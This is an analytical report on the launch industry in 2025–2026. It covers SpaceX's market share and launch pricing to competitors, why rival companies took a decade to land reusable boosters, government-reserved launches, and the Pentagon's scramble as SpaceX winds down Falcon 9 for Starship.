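SpaceX has reserved customers as well. In 2025 it made 11 of the 12 larger national security launches for the US government, plus five crew and cargo flights to the International Space Station for NASA. SpaceX's share changes a lot depending on which launches one leaves out:

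| Launches counted in 2025 | World | SpaceX | SpaceX's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 329 | 165 | 50% |
| Without Starlink | 207 | 43 | 21% |
| Also without China, Russia and Starship tests | 92 | 43 | 47% |
| Also without those US security and NASA launches | 75 | 27 | 36% |

The last row is the closest of the four to a share of launches open to competition, but it is still not very close, because it includes Indian, Japanese and European government satellites launched on national rockets, as well as some other American government launches.

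Leaving Starlink out can also make SpaceX look weaker than it is. Starlink launches serve 13.6 million subscribers who could have chosen another internet service where one exists, whereas a Chinese reconnaissance satellite flies on a Chinese rocket whatever the rocket costs. Starlink launches also spread SpaceX's fixed costs over more flights, which lets it bid lower for outside customers. The 21% measures SpaceX's share of the world's other launch work, but it is a poor guide to how hard SpaceX would be to compete with.

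### Selling launches to Starlink's competitors

SpaceX also launches satellites for companies that compete with Starlink. The customers listed in its prospectus include OneWeb, which has its own internet network in low orbit, and the older satellite operators Eutelsat and SES. OneWeb relied on Russian Soyuz rockets until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia then demanded new political guarantees before it would launch the next satellites, and OneWeb turned to SpaceX within weeks.

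Amazon at first avoided SpaceX when buying launches for its internet network, Amazon Leo (formerly Kuiper). It ordered up to 83 launches from Arianespace, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin, which Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, owns. Amazon later bought a few from SpaceX.

Lionnet estimates that the 83 launches could cost Amazon $6–10 billion and would put up only half as many satellites as the roughly 6,000 Starlink had deployed by mid-2024. Amazon would therefore pay roughly $2–3.3 million to launch each satellite, while Starlink pays about $1 million if a Falcon 9 launch costs SpaceX $28 million and carries 29 satellites. Lionnet thinks Starlink's terms would cut Amazon's launch bill by more than half, and that without such terms Amazon's network may never break even.

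Amazon would not get those terms by buying launches from SpaceX. At list price, with 29 satellites on each rocket, it would pay about $2.6 million per satellite, which is within the range Lionnet estimates for Amazon's other launches. SpaceX would make tens of millions of dollars in profit on each flight, which it could spend on Starlink.

SpaceX gains from these sales even though they help a competitor. If Amazon can launch on another rocket, SpaceX would lose the profit by turning it away, and a rival rocket maker would get the work. Refusing would also attract attention from competition authorities. SpaceX's incentives would change if it had the only rocket available, because it could then decide how quickly its competitors built their networks. SpaceX also loses little when a customer is late, because it can launch Starlink satellites instead.

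Competing rocket companies suspect that SpaceX charges too little, while Lionnet argues that satellite companies pay too much. Both complaints can be valid for the same $74 million launch, since that price may be lower than another rocket's cost and still more than twice what Starlink pays.

Economists call the satellite companies' problem a margin squeeze, which occurs when a company sells its competitors something they need at a price that leaves them little room to match its own product. Lionnet, whose trade association represents European companies that compete with SpaceX, asks whether SpaceX's markup is fair and suggests that NASA and the Pentagon might also want to audit what they pay. The size of the markup alone doesn't show whether it is fair, because a company that took the risk of developing a cheaper rocket would normally expect to profit from it. Starlink's subscribers also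 benefit from launches at cost if SpaceX passes on some of the saving.

A regulator could require SpaceX to charge Starlink's competitors the same launch price as Starlink, as some countries have done with telephone companies that own the local lines. But SpaceX's accounts contain no internal launch price, so the regulator would first have to work out what a Starlink launch costs. The rule would also reduce SpaceX's reward for making launches cheaper. Without such a rule, a satellite company that wants launches at cost needs its own reusable rocket, or at least a second provider that has one and is willing to compete on price.

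## Europe, China and the American rivals after the first booster landing

SpaceX landed its first Falcon 9 booster in December 2015 and flew a used one in March 2017. No other company landed the booster of an orbital rocket until Blue Origin did in November 2025, almost ten years after SpaceX's first landing. Two Chinese rockets followed in the summer of 2026. Ars Technica's *The floodgates are open after another Chinese company lands a reusable rocket* (2026) lists four more American companies that are developing reusable rockets and estimates that China has about as many.

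SpaceX broadcast its landings, and any competitor could study the outline of the design. Competitors might still have taken a decade to follow because landing a booster is difficult, they doubted that anyone would buy so many launches, they had no large customer, or they lacked money. Each company faced a different mix of these problems, so comparing the companies can show roughly how much each problem mattered.

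### Why older rockets could not land

A rocket's thrust must exceed its full weight at liftoff, but a returning booster is almost empty. The combined thrust of Falcon 9's nine engines is about 31 times the empty booster's weight. The thrust of a single engine is about 3.4 times that weight, or about 1.4 times when throttled to 40%, which is low enough for a controlled landing.

To copy SpaceX, the established companies needed new rockets with new engines, because adding legs to their existing rockets would not have been enough. The Atlas V, which United Launch Alliance was flying in 2015, has one large booster engine. Even at the engine's lowest setting, its thrust is nearly nine times the weight of the empty booster. A booster falling at 200 metres a second would stop in less than three seconds, leaving almost no time to correct an error. The engine also can't restart in flight, and neither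 can the main engine on Europe's Ariane rockets.

| Rocket | Company | Planned first flight | First flight | Booster engines | First booster landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 6 | ArianeGroup | 2020 | July 2024 | 1, plus solid-fuel motors | Not designed to land |
| Vulcan | United Launch Alliance | 2019 | January 2024 | 2, plus solid-fuel motors | Not designed to land |
| New Glenn | Blue Origin | 2020 | January 2025 | 7 | November 2025 |
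| Neutron | Rocket Lab | 2024 | Expected 2027 | 9 | – |
| Nova | Stoke Space | 2025 | Expected 2027 | 7 | – |
| Long March 10B | China's state manufacturer | – | July 2026 | 7 | July 2026 |
| Zhuque-3 | LandSpace | 2025 | December 2025 | 9 | August 2026 |

A company that already builds orbital rockets seems to need about three years to learn to land a booster. SpaceX flew its first low test hop in September 2012 and landed a Falcon 9 booster 39 months later. The Chinese company LandSpace made its first vertical landing test in January 2024 and landed an orbital booster 31 months later. Both companies began design work before these tests, so the figures are minimums, but they don't explain most of the ten years.

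Blue Origin landed New Shepard, a smaller rocket that flies straight up to space and back down, a month before SpaceX's first landing. The company took another ten years to land an orbital booster, mostly because it still had to build an orbital rocket.

SpaceX also practised cheaply by trying its early landings on boosters that had just finished launches for paying customers, so a crash cost little more than throwing the booster away as usual. A company that rarely launched, or had no rocket yet, couldn't learn this way. But later companies needed fewer attempts. New Glenn and Zhuque-3 each landed on their second flight, and Long March 10B landed on its first.

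### Ariane 6 and the idle factory

In December 2014, a year before SpaceX's first landing, European ministers approved Ariane 6, an expendable rocket planned to fly in 2020 and cost about half as much as Ariane 5. Europe had led the commercial market with expendable rockets, and nobody had yet landed a booster after launching a satellite, let alone flown one again cheaply.

In 2018, Alain Charmeau, then head of ArianeGroup, still argued against reuse. He told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* that if Europe had ten guaranteed launches a year and a rocket that could fly ten times, his company would build only one rocket a year. He said he could not send his workers home until the following year.

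This contains a serious point about costs, although critics have often mocked it as a defence of jobs. The formula used for the Shuttle and Falcon 9, B/N + R + E + F/n, treats the cost of building a booster, B, as fixed, but B depends on how many boosters the factory builds. Suppose a booster factory costs $200 million a year to keep open and each booster adds $10 million. A booster then costs $30 million if the factory builds ten a year and $210 million if it builds one.

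Now suppose each booster can fly ten times, with $1 million of refurbishment per flight. Recovery ships and workshops cost $50 million a year at ten flights and $100 million at a hundred. These numbers are invented and exclude costs that are the same with or without reuse.

| $ millions per flight | 10 a year, expendable | 10 a year, reusable | 100 a year, expendable | 100 a year, reusable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
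| Booster factory | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Added cost of each booster | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Refurbishment | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| Recovery ships and workshops | – | 5 | – | 1 |
| Total | 30 | 27 | 12 | 5 |

At ten flights a year, reuse saves $3 million per flight, or $30 million a year. If developing it costs $1 billion, as it did for SpaceX, the savings take 33 years to repay that. At a hundred flights a year, reuse saves $700 million a year and repays its development in about 17 months. The table understates the cost of the expendable rocket at the higher rate, since a factory that builds a hundred boosters a year would surely cost more than one that builds ten.

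If c is the added cost of each booster and ΔF the yearly cost of recovery ships and workshops, then

yearly saving = n[c(1 − 1/N) − R] − ΔF.

The cost of the factory drops out of the comparison because the provider pays it either way. This is Charmeau's argument in algebraic form, and at ten flights a year it is correct as long as the factory can't shrink. If a provider building one booster a year could close half the factory, reuse would save $130 million a year and repay its development cost in less than eight years.

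Closing half the factory would have been politically difficult in Europe. ESA generally spends each government's contribution on companies in that country, and companies in 13 countries build parts of Ariane 6. Several of those governments were paying partly for the work.

Reuse leaves less of SpaceX's factory idle because the company still throws away the upper stage. In August 2026 its fleet had only 26 boosters, according to Spaceflight Now's *LandSpace becomes first commercial Chinese company to land an orbital-class booster* (2026), so it doesn't need to build many new ones. But it made 165 upper stages for its 2025 launches. These have the same diameter as the booster and use a version of the same engine, so much of the factory stays busy. Ariane 6 has different engines on its main stage and upper stage, so reusing the main stage would have left its engine production line with little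 work.

Charmeau's argument is weakest where it treats the flight rate as fixed. Europe's flight rate was low partly because its rockets were expensive, and SpaceX escaped the same limit by creating its own demand with Starlink. Europe had no similar network planned in 2014, and even now the European Union's planned internet network, IRIS², has only about 290 satellites, which would need about 15 launches at 20 per rocket. To pay for itself, a reusable Ariane would probably have needed a much larger European network, and investors or governments willing to fund it. Bruno Le Maire, who became France's finance minister in 2017, later said that Europe had taken the wrong path in 2014.

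Although Europe had chosen the simpler rocket, Ariane 6 first flew on 9 July 2024, four years late, delayed by the pandemic and by problems with the upper stage and launch site. It put satellites into orbit, but a fault in a small power unit kept the upper stage from making its final burn. Development cost roughly €4 billion, well over twice what SpaceX spent developing Falcon 9, including its reusability.

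Europe also lost its other rockets during the delay. Russia withdrew its Soyuz rockets from French Guiana after invading Ukraine in 2022. Europe's smaller rocket, Vega C, failed that December and did not fly again for two years. Ariane 5 made its last flight in July 2023. European institutions therefore turned to Falcon 9, which launched ESA's Euclid telescope in July 2023 and, in 2024, the EarthCARE climate satellite, the Hera asteroid probe and four satellites for Galileo, Europe's navigation system.

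The European Commission reportedly paid about €180 million for the two Galileo launches, or €90 million each, well above the advertised price of a Falcon 9. Europe had built Ariane to avoid depending on foreign rockets. In June 2024, days before Ariane 6 first flew, Europe's weather-satellite agency, Eumetsat, moved a satellite from Ariane 6 to Falcon 9.

### New Glenn, Vulcan, Neutron and Nova

Blue Origin had the most money and the least doubt about reuse. Jeff Bezos said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to fund the company. In 2016 he had announced New Glenn, a rocket with a reusable booster, and said it would fly by 2020. It reached orbit on its first flight, in January 2025, but lost the booster. On the second flight, in November, the booster landed on a ship. Ars Technica's *Will Russia's answer to the Falcon 9 rocket ever take flight?* (2026) notes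 that Blue Origin has since reflown a booster. It did so within about six months of the landing, compared with 15 months for SpaceX.

On 28 May 2026, another New Glenn exploded on its pad at Cape Canaveral during an engine test. A photograph in *Blue Origin vows to resume New Glenn flights by year's end* (Spaceflight Now, 2026) shows the carrier that raises the rocket lying in wreckage, a ruined lightning tower and damage near the base of the main tower. A large hangar nearby survived. *We May Finally Know Why New Glenn Exploded on the Launch Pad* (Phelan, 2026) reports that in early August Blue Origin said it had found the cause and would have a fix by the end of the month. The fault was in an oxygen valve on one of the engines. *Blue Origin rebuilds tower at Cape Canaveral Space Force Base* (Bower, 2026) reports that, according to the company's chief executive, the tower had been rebuilt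 by 26 October.

SpaceX had a similar accident in September 2016, when a Falcon 9 blew up on its pad before an engine test. It resumed launches from California four and a half months later, although the damaged Florida pad took more than a year to reopen. New Glenn had only one working pad, so Blue Origin had to rebuild it before the rocket could fly again.

United Launch Alliance was more cautious. It announced Vulcan in 2015 to replace both its older rockets, and planned to recover only the two booster engines. The engine section would separate from the tanks and come down by parachute behind an inflatable heat shield. This suits a company that launches rarely, because the rocket doesn't have to save propellant for landing and the factory still has tanks to build for every flight. So far, however, United Launch Alliance has flown Vulcan as an expendable rocket.

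United Launch Alliance's owners, Boeing and Lockheed Martin, were reluctant to pay for Vulcan and at first approved money for it only one quarter at a time. Blue Origin delivered the rocket's BE-4 engines years late. Vulcan first flew in January 2024, about five years after the original target. New Glenn uses the same engine, so one serious defect could affect both of the large American alternatives to Falcon 9.

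Vulcan's faults in flight have come from the solid-fuel motors strapped to its sides. On its second flight, in October 2024, the nozzle fell off one of them, which investigators traced to a defective piece of insulation. The rocket compensated and reached its planned orbit. On the fourth flight, in February 2026, another motor malfunctioned. The payload again reached orbit, but the military stopped using Vulcan while engineers investigated. Vulcan flew only once in 2025, so United Launch Alliance has had few chances to find and fix such faults.

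Rocket Lab, which built a business on small launches before trying a larger rocket, is probably in the best commercial position of the newcomers. Its larger rocket, Neutron, should carry 13 tonnes to low Earth orbit and land its booster. A flaw in a composite tank has pushed Neutron's first flight into 2027 (Jspace News, *Rocket Lab posts $268 million quarter, expects Neutron in 2027*, 2026). Customers have kept ordering despite the delay, and the company sold eight Neutron launches for more than $515 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Boucher, *Rocket Lab Q3 2026*, 2026).

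EconoTimes' *Rocket Lab's Neutron Manifest Reaches 16 Before First Flight* (2026) adds that several of these contracts have a base price of $70 million, up from $55 million. At that price, a full Neutron costs about $5,400 per kilogram, compared with about $4,200 for a Falcon 9 with a recovered booster. Rocket Lab is charging close to what SpaceX charges for a launch, but for a smaller rocket that has never flown, so these customers evidently want something other than the lowest price per kilogram. They may not need more than 13 tonnes, or may not want to depend on SpaceX.

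Neutron's 16 orders fill its schedule into the 2030s. Spread over 2027 to 2029, they would amount to about five launches a year, so Rocket Lab will initially fly too rarely for reuse to save much, if anything. Most of its $268 million of revenue that quarter came from building satellites, which helps support the company in the meantime.

Stoke Space plans to recover both stages of its Nova rocket, which is harder than recovering only the booster. Falcon 9 discards its upper stage, the largest remaining cost of each flight. Nova's upper stage would have to survive the return from orbit, as the Shuttle did, and Stoke plans to protect it with a metal heat shield cooled from inside instead of fragile tiles. Space Daily reported in February 2026 that Stoke had enlarged a funding round from $510 million to $860 million. Like Neutron, Nova has not yet flown.

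### China's first landings

China recovered an orbital booster for the second time less than nine months after its first attempt. On 3 December 2025, LandSpace's Zhuque-3 reached orbit on its first flight, but its booster crashed near the landing pad. Footage described by Wall (2026), in *Relive private Chinese rocket's explosive 1st landing attempt*, shows a small explosion during the descent and the booster in flames when it hit the ground. A few weeks later, the state-developed Long March 12A also reached orbit but lost its booster.

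China's state manufacturer recovered a booster on 10 July 2026, on the first flight of Long March 10B. Ars Technica's *China recovered its first reusable rocket and showed a new way* (2026) describes how the booster came down into a four-legged frame on a ship, where a grid of tensioned cables caught it as its engines shut down. The booster therefore needs no legs, which should reduce the payload lost to recovery, but it has to hit a small target at sea.

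Zhuque-3's booster landed on legs at a site on land on 19 August. After the December crash, LandSpace had strengthened the booster's heat protection and reduced the number of engines it lit for landing, according to Xinhua's *China launches Zhuque-3, achieving its first rocket recovery on land* (2026). The state news agency called the mission a complete success. Spaceflight Now adds that videos showed a fire near the engines after touchdown, which could matter a great deal for reusing them.

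Landing a booster saves money only once it flies again. *Making history! China lands rocket during an orbital launch for 1st time* (Wall, 2026) reports that the makers of Long March 10B planned to refly theirs by the end of 2026. LandSpace said it would refly its own as soon as possible. Xinhua cites a Chinese financial newspaper's warning that the economics of reuse depend on the booster's remaining life, its maintenance costs and the time between flights. The Shuttle had trouble with both maintenance costs and the time between flights.

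If refurbishment is cheap, Chinese companies may have slightly more to gain from reuse than SpaceX did. Xinhua puts the booster at about 70% of the cost of a rocket, compared with Musk's 60% for Falcon 9. If recovery and refurbishment cost 10% as much as an expendable rocket and landing reduces the payload by 25%, the break-even formula used for Falcon 9 gives two flights for a Chinese booster, compared with 2.4 for Falcon 9. If landing reduces the payload by 40%, the figures are 3.5 and six.

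Zhuque-3 is smaller than Falcon 9. The Next Web's *China lands a rocket booster on the ground for the first time* gives its payload capacity without booster recovery as 14.2 tonnes, compared with Falcon 9's 22.8. Zhuque-3's fixed costs per tonne will be higher unless it flies more often or costs less to run.

China does have a plausible source of that many flights. It is building two large internet networks, Guowang and Qianfan, with plans for about 13,000 and 15,000 satellites. By the end of 2025 each had only a little over a hundred in orbit. If the satellites last five years, as Starlink's do, and 20 fit on a rocket, keeping both networks at full size would take

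28,000 ÷ 5 ÷ 20 = 280 launches a year.

That is three times as many launches as China made in 2025. Even a quarter of the planned satellites would require 70 launches a year. The networks may be smaller than planned, since the OECD warns that many companies file plans for satellites they will never build, sometimes just to reserve frequencies. But the Chinese government has strategic reasons to want its own Starlink, and it would not use an American rocket to launch it.

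A Chinese rocket maker quoted by CGTN (2025) said that its costs could fall towards $3,000 per kilogram if it recovered its boosters and flew about three times a month. At that rate, or 36 flights a year, reuse in the invented example above would save about $240 million a year and repay its development cost in a little over four years. Europe does not launch often enough for reuse to pay. China may soon do so, but several Chinese companies will split those launches.

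### Where the ten years went

Engineering difficulty explains most of Blue Origin's delay. The company had money, wanted reuse from the start and had already landed a rocket in 2015, but landing was a smaller part of the work than it appeared. Blue Origin still had to develop a large engine, a factory and an orbital rocket almost from nothing. Neutron's tank problems are a similar engineering difficulty.

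Doubt about demand mattered more in Europe and at United Launch Alliance. Both had decades of experience with orbital rockets, and Europe spent more on an expendable rocket than SpaceX spent on a reusable one. Neither expected to sell enough launches to justify reuse, and they were probably right, since even SpaceX sold only 11 launches to customers in 2020.

In 2022 Amazon ordered 18 launches on Ariane 6, 38 on Vulcan and up to 27 on New Glenn for its internet network. At least 56 of the possible 83 launches were on rockets with disposable boosters. The order gave the makers of those rockets years of work, but it came too late to change their designs and gave them little reason to start again. A customer that large in 2014 might have changed Europe's calculation about reusable boosters. SpaceX had no such customer either, so it created its own demand by building Starlink.

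Lack of capital is the weakest explanation, at least for the larger companies. It probably held back startups, which had to raise hundreds of millions of dollars before selling a launch, but investors became much more willing to fund them once SpaceX had proved the idea. The $860 million Stoke raised is more than twice what SpaceX spent developing Falcon 1 and the original Falcon 9 together. At the end of 2025, LandSpace applied to raise about 7.5 billion yuan (roughly $1 billion) on the Shanghai stock exchange.

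So rivals spent most of the ten years starting late and then waiting for new rockets. The companies best able to copy SpaceX had the weakest financial reasons to do it. Another company was the most eager to try, but it had no orbital rocket to modify.

### Reserved launches keep other rockets flying

SpaceX carried more than four-fifths of the world's payload mass in 2025, but Russia, China, Europe, Japan and India all still launch their own satellites. So do Israel, Iran and the two Koreas, though much less often. Governments keep these rockets flying by reserving launches for them, whereas in most industries a company this far behind on cost would lose its customers and close.

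The invented provider from the first section has yearly fixed costs of $500 million and a marginal cost of $20 million per launch. Suppose its government buys five launches a year at $120 million each. Each launch contributes $100 million towards fixed costs, so the five cover them. The provider can then sell five more launches to commercial customers at a competitor's price of $65 million, which is below its own average cost of $70 million, and still make $45 million on each.

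So a provider can survive, and even win some contracts, with costs far above SpaceX's. In the example, taxpayers pay $275 million a year more than five launches would cost at the competitor's price, and in return their country keeps a rocket that no foreign company or government can refuse to launch.

In November 2023, ESA's member governments agreed to support Ariane 6 with up to €340 million a year, from its 16th launch to its 42nd, and to give it at least four government missions a year. At nine launches a year, that support comes to up to about €38 million per launch, not including what governments pay for their own missions.

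Providers without enough reserved demand have fared much worse. Ukraine's Zenit relied on Russian parts and on customers in Russia and other countries. The conflict between Ukraine and Russia cut off the Russian parts and buyers, and Zenit has not flown since 2017. Russia's Proton used to launch several Western satellites a year but has had hardly any foreign customers since 2019. It was hurt by Falcon 9's prices, its own failures and later sanctions. Russian government payloads nevertheless kept Roscosmos flying, and it made 17 launches in 2025.

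The OECD counts more than 30 small-rocket projects announced in the past decade, over a dozen of them in Europe, many with help from national programmes or ESA. It does not expect all of them to survive commercially. A small rocket is cheaper to develop than a large one and can give a country its own access to orbit, but even dozens of launches a year would add little to the total mass launched into orbit worldwide.

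Reserved launches can also reduce the incentive to catch up. At the four flights a year that Europe guarantees Ariane 6, reusing the hypothetical booster from the factory example would lose $18 million a year, before development costs. Commercial sales would improve that result, but governments that guarantee only a handful of launches mostly keep a provider in business at a flight rate where expendable rockets make sense. China also reserves its launches, but it may soon reserve enough to make reuse worthwhile.

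## The Pentagon and the retirement of Falcon 9

The US military reserves its launches for American rockets, much as China and Russia reserve theirs for domestic ones, but it also tries to keep at least two American providers in business. In 2025 SpaceX still made 11 of the military's 12 larger launches. In 2026 the company began turning away orders for Falcon 9, the rocket it relied on for most of this work.

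### When SpaceX was the challenger

A 2003 law makes it American policy to have at least two launch vehicles, or families of vehicles, that can carry any national security payload. The law doesn't require two companies, and from 2006 United Launch Alliance met it alone with the Atlas V and the Delta IV. Until 2015 it was the only company certified to launch national security satellites, according to the website New Space Economy.

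SpaceX wanted that business, and in April 2014 it sued the Air Force, which bought the military's launches at the time, for ordering a large batch of rockets from United Launch Alliance without taking other bids. The Air Force argued that no other company had a certified rocket. To certify one, military engineers examine its design, manufacture and flight record closely enough to trust it with a satellite that may have cost a billion dollars. The two sides settled in January 2015, and the Air Force certified Falcon 9 that May, five years after the rocket's first flight.

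The settlement opened the market, but the Pentagon didn't always get two bids. In 2016 SpaceX won a contract to launch a GPS satellite for $83 million after United Launch Alliance declined to compete. In August 2020 the Pentagon chose the same two companies for more than 30 heavy launches planned for fiscal 2022 to 2027, as Strout reported in *SpaceX and ULA win massive national security launch contracts* (2020). United Launch Alliance was to fly about 60% of them, although its new rocket, Vulcan, was more than three years from its first flight.

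### How the Pentagon divides its launches

The Space Force, a separate service since 2019, now buys these launches in two groups, called lanes. Lane 1 is for emerging providers and Lane 2 is for rockets that can fly more demanding missions (Albon, *Space Force seeks bids for next phase of national security launches*, 2023). In April 2025 three companies won Lane 2 contracts worth $13.5 billion (Albon, *Space Force issues $13.5 billion in contracts to 3 launch firms*, 2025). The contracts cover 54 launches between 2027 and 2032. SpaceX is due to make 28 of them, United Launch Alliance 19 and Blue Origin up to seven.

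The Space Force assigns the missions a year at a time. On 1 October 2025, it gave SpaceX five of the seven missions for fiscal 2026 and United Launch Alliance the other two. Blue Origin got none because the Space Force had not yet certified New Glenn, as Hornung notes in *Space Force awards launch missions to SpaceX, ULA* (2025).

The prices of these missions come from Space Systems Command, which handles purchasing for the Space Force. The table compares them with two later orders, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine and Aviation Week's *SpaceX Secures $1.6 Billion To Launch Space-Based Sensing Sats*.

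| Order | Provider | Launches | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane 2, October 2025 | SpaceX | 5 | $714 million | $143 million |
| Lane 2, October 2025 | United Launch Alliance | 2 | $428 million | $214 million |
| Lane 1, January 2026 | SpaceX | 9 | $739 million | $82 million |
| Sensing satellites, July 2026 | SpaceX | 18 | $1,600 million | $89 million |

The averages give a rough idea of what a second provider costs. If SpaceX had taken all seven Lane 2 missions at its own average price, the Pentagon would have saved

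428 − 2 × 143 ≈ $142 million.

The missions differ in difficulty, so the true premium could be quite a bit higher or lower. But $142 million is a modest price for insurance if the second rocket is available when the first one isn't.

Lane 1 has more companies on contract, but SpaceX won all nine missions awarded in January 2026. In July the Space Force added Impulse Space and Relativity, bringing the total to seven, as Aviation Week's *Impulse Space, Relativity Join NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Contract* reports. It also tripled the lane's spending limit to $17 billion, according to SatNews' *US Space Force Triples NSSL Phase 3 Lane 1 Capacity to $17B* (2026).

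A place on the contract only lets a company bid, and a newcomer must complete a successful first launch before it can win an order. Of the seven companies, only SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin had put a medium-sized or large rocket into orbit. That summer, Falcon 9 was the only one of their rockets the military could use freely.

### Missions move to Falcon 9 as SpaceX winds it down

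The Space Force was already moving missions off Vulcan before the rocket's motor problem in February 2026. In January it switched a GPS satellite to Falcon 9 to get it into orbit sooner, according to Spaceflight Now. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Reassigns GPS III Launch to SpaceX's Falcon 9* reported that Vulcan still had seven national security launches scheduled for the year.

After the February malfunction, the Space Force moved another GPS satellite, the last of its series, to Falcon 9. In exchange, United Launch Alliance received the USSF-70 mission, which will launch no earlier than summer 2028. In *USSF prioritizes GPS III capability delivery timeline, executes launch provider exchange*, the Space Force's Space Systems Command presents the swap as evidence of the service's flexibility. United Launch Alliance kept the same number of missions, but it lost a flight in a year when it had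 very few.

On 24 July Bloomberg reported that SpaceX was refusing some orders for dedicated Falcon 9 launches after 2028. It had also stopped taking new bookings for shared rides and making some of the rocket's disposable parts, including the large structure of the upper stage. Bloomberg's sources thought some flights for the Pentagon and NASA might continue. These details come from IT之家's Chinese summary, *星舰商业化倒计时，SpaceX停止接收2028年后猎鹰9号发射订单* (2026).

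The report about the upper stage matters most, if it is right. SpaceX's boosters could make hundreds more flights, but each flight uses up an upper stage. Once upper-stage production ends, SpaceX can launch only as many more times as it has upper stages in storage. SpaceX sold the Space Force 18 more Falcon 9 launches five days after Bloomberg's report, so it presumably had a stock of upper stages or could still make them.

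Musk confirmed the general plan on 22 August. He wrote that it would make sense to move production resources from Falcon to Starship once Starship was "flying reliably several times per week". Dinner (2026) adds in *Goodbye, Falcon 9* that SpaceX may end all but a few Falcon 9 missions from 2028. The remaining missions would probably carry crews and supplies to the International Space Station.

By September, executives at a space conference in Paris were saying privately that nobody could buy a Falcon 9 for a commercial mission any more, though SpaceX had not formally announced this. Foust (2026) writes in *Coming to terms with the end of the Falcon 9* that the industry had relied on the rocket as much for its availability as for its price. Demand for launches already exceeded supply, and both Vulcan and New Glenn were grounded.

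On 22 October Politico reported that the military had the same problem. The Space Force had recently tried to order launches for three future missions, but SpaceX declined all three and no other company offered a rocket. Two of the missions were for the Space Development Agency, which is building a network of hundreds of low-orbiting satellites to relay data and track missiles. In InternetUA's *SpaceX може залишити Пентагон без ракет для запуску супутників* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Politico's article, Space Force officials did not dispute the shortage. They acknowledged that the industry would go through a period of adjustment and said they were working with customers and providers to secure the launches they needed.

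The same day, SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026) reported that SpaceX was taking on six more launches. SpaceX probably accepted these six missions and refused three others because of when they would fly. The satellites for the missions moved from Vulcan are ready or nearly ready, so SpaceX can launch them while Falcon 9 is still in full service. The Space Force usually orders new missions two or three years ahead, so a launch ordered in late 2026 would fall around 2028 or 2029, when SpaceX wants to be flying Starship.

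### Why SpaceX would refuse paying customers

SpaceX's explanation is that Starship will be more efficient and more profitable, according to the passage of Politico's article quoted in Political Wire's *Space Force Scrambles as SpaceX Retires Its Major Rocket* (2026). That doesn't mean Falcon 9 would lose money on government work alone. In 2025 SpaceX made 16 launches for the military's larger missions and NASA's space station flights. With the $500 million of yearly fixed costs assumed earlier and Musk's marginal cost of $15 million, 16 launches a year would cost

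500/16 + 15 ≈ $46 million each.

The Space Force paid an average of $89 million per launch in July. Even if the real fixed costs were twice as high, each launch would cost SpaceX about $78 million, so it would still make a profit.

But the engineers, factory space and pads that keep Falcon 9 flying would probably earn SpaceX more if it used them for Starship. The new Starlink satellites are too large for Falcon 9, and each has about ten times the capacity of a current one. Starship carried 26 of them on its first orbital flight. Boyle (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship Rocket Does Its Job During First Orbital Flight*, quotes a SpaceX commentator who equated this to 20 Falcon 9 flights in terms of bandwidth. The article's own figures support a smaller number:

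26 × 10 ÷ 29 ≈ 9 flights,

since a Falcon 9 carries 29 of the current satellites. At Eurospace's estimate of $28 million per launch, nine flights cost about $250 million. A Starship flight could cost several times as much as a Falcon 9 flight and still save SpaceX a lot of money.

Starlink gave SpaceX the flight rate that made Falcon 9 cheap, and now it gives the company a reason to retire the rocket. Other customers accounted for only 43 of SpaceX's 165 launches in 2025, so their needs have limited influence on the decision. Economists usually worry that a dominant supplier will raise prices, and SpaceX's military prices are well above its advertised price. But its power showed more clearly in 2026 in its ability to decide when to stop selling a rocket that its customers had no good way to replace.

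The Pentagon has some power over when Falcon 9 retires. It could pay SpaceX more to keep a small Falcon 9 operation running, or order enough upper stages to last until other rockets are ready. The Defense Production Act of 1950 also lets the government require companies to accept defence orders and put them ahead of other work. But the order would have to come before SpaceX dismantles the production line and moves its staff, because rebuilding the line could take years.

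### Starship after 15 flights

SpaceX had flown Starship 15 times by early December 2026, and the last two flights reached orbit.

| Flight | Date | Upper stage | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 24 July | Stayed short of orbit; released satellites that later burned up; splashed down intact | Splashed down after some engines failed to relight |
| 14 | 28 September | Reached orbit and released 26 satellites; splashed down early after an engine shut down | Splashed down after losing one engine on the way up |
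| 15 | 13–14 November | Released 26 satellites; launch tower caught it after 22½ hours | Splashed down after SpaceX cancelled a catch |

The table draws on Boyle's *Lucky 13! Starship Deploys Starlink Satellites and Splashes Down Intact* (2026) for the July flight and Xinhua's *SpaceX completes 15th Starship flight test, spacecraft caught by launch tower* (2026) for the November flight. In November SpaceX caught an upper stage for the first time. It had planned to catch the booster too but diverted it for safety reasons. It had already caught boosters on three earlier flights (Boyle, *SpaceX Launches Starship But Passes Up Booster Catch for Safety's Sake*, 2026). SpaceX has yet to recover both stages from one flight or fly an upper stage twice, and the Shuttle's history shows that much can go wrong between landing a vehicle from orbit and flying it again cheaply.

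Starship flights are getting closer together. Flight 14 came 66 days after Flight 13, and Flight 15 came 46 days after that. Lausson (2026), in *Le vol 16 de la fusée géante Starship en 33 jours*, reports that SpaceX was aiming to launch Flight 16 no earlier than 16 December, 33 days after Flight 15.

Musk's condition for winding down Falcon is much more demanding. Three flights a week would be about 156 a year, a rate that Falcon 9 reached only in 2025, 15 years after its first flight. Starship should reach that rate faster because SpaceX now has far more money and experience, and its own satellites to launch. In September Musk said that hourly flights were two to three years away. That would be 8,760 flights a year, about 27 times the world total for 2025. SpaceX could miss this target by a wide margin and still fly Starship often enough to replace Falcon 9.

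But SpaceX seems to be limiting Falcon 9 bookings by date, while Musk's condition depends on Starship's performance. If Starship is late, SpaceX can delay the retirement and launch more of its older satellites. A customer without a booking might not get a launch, particularly if SpaceX has already stopped making upper stages.

### Satellites built for other rockets

Many military satellites aren't designed to fit Starship, according to Politico. Starship's current version releases Starlink satellites one at a time from a dispenser, which works for flat satellites designed to stack. A large reconnaissance or navigation satellite usually stands on a ring at the top of a rocket, under a fairing that splits open. To launch one, Starship would need a much larger opening and a different mounting. Satellite makers also test their satellites against the vibration and noise of particular rockets,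 so they would have to repeat some of these tests for Starship.

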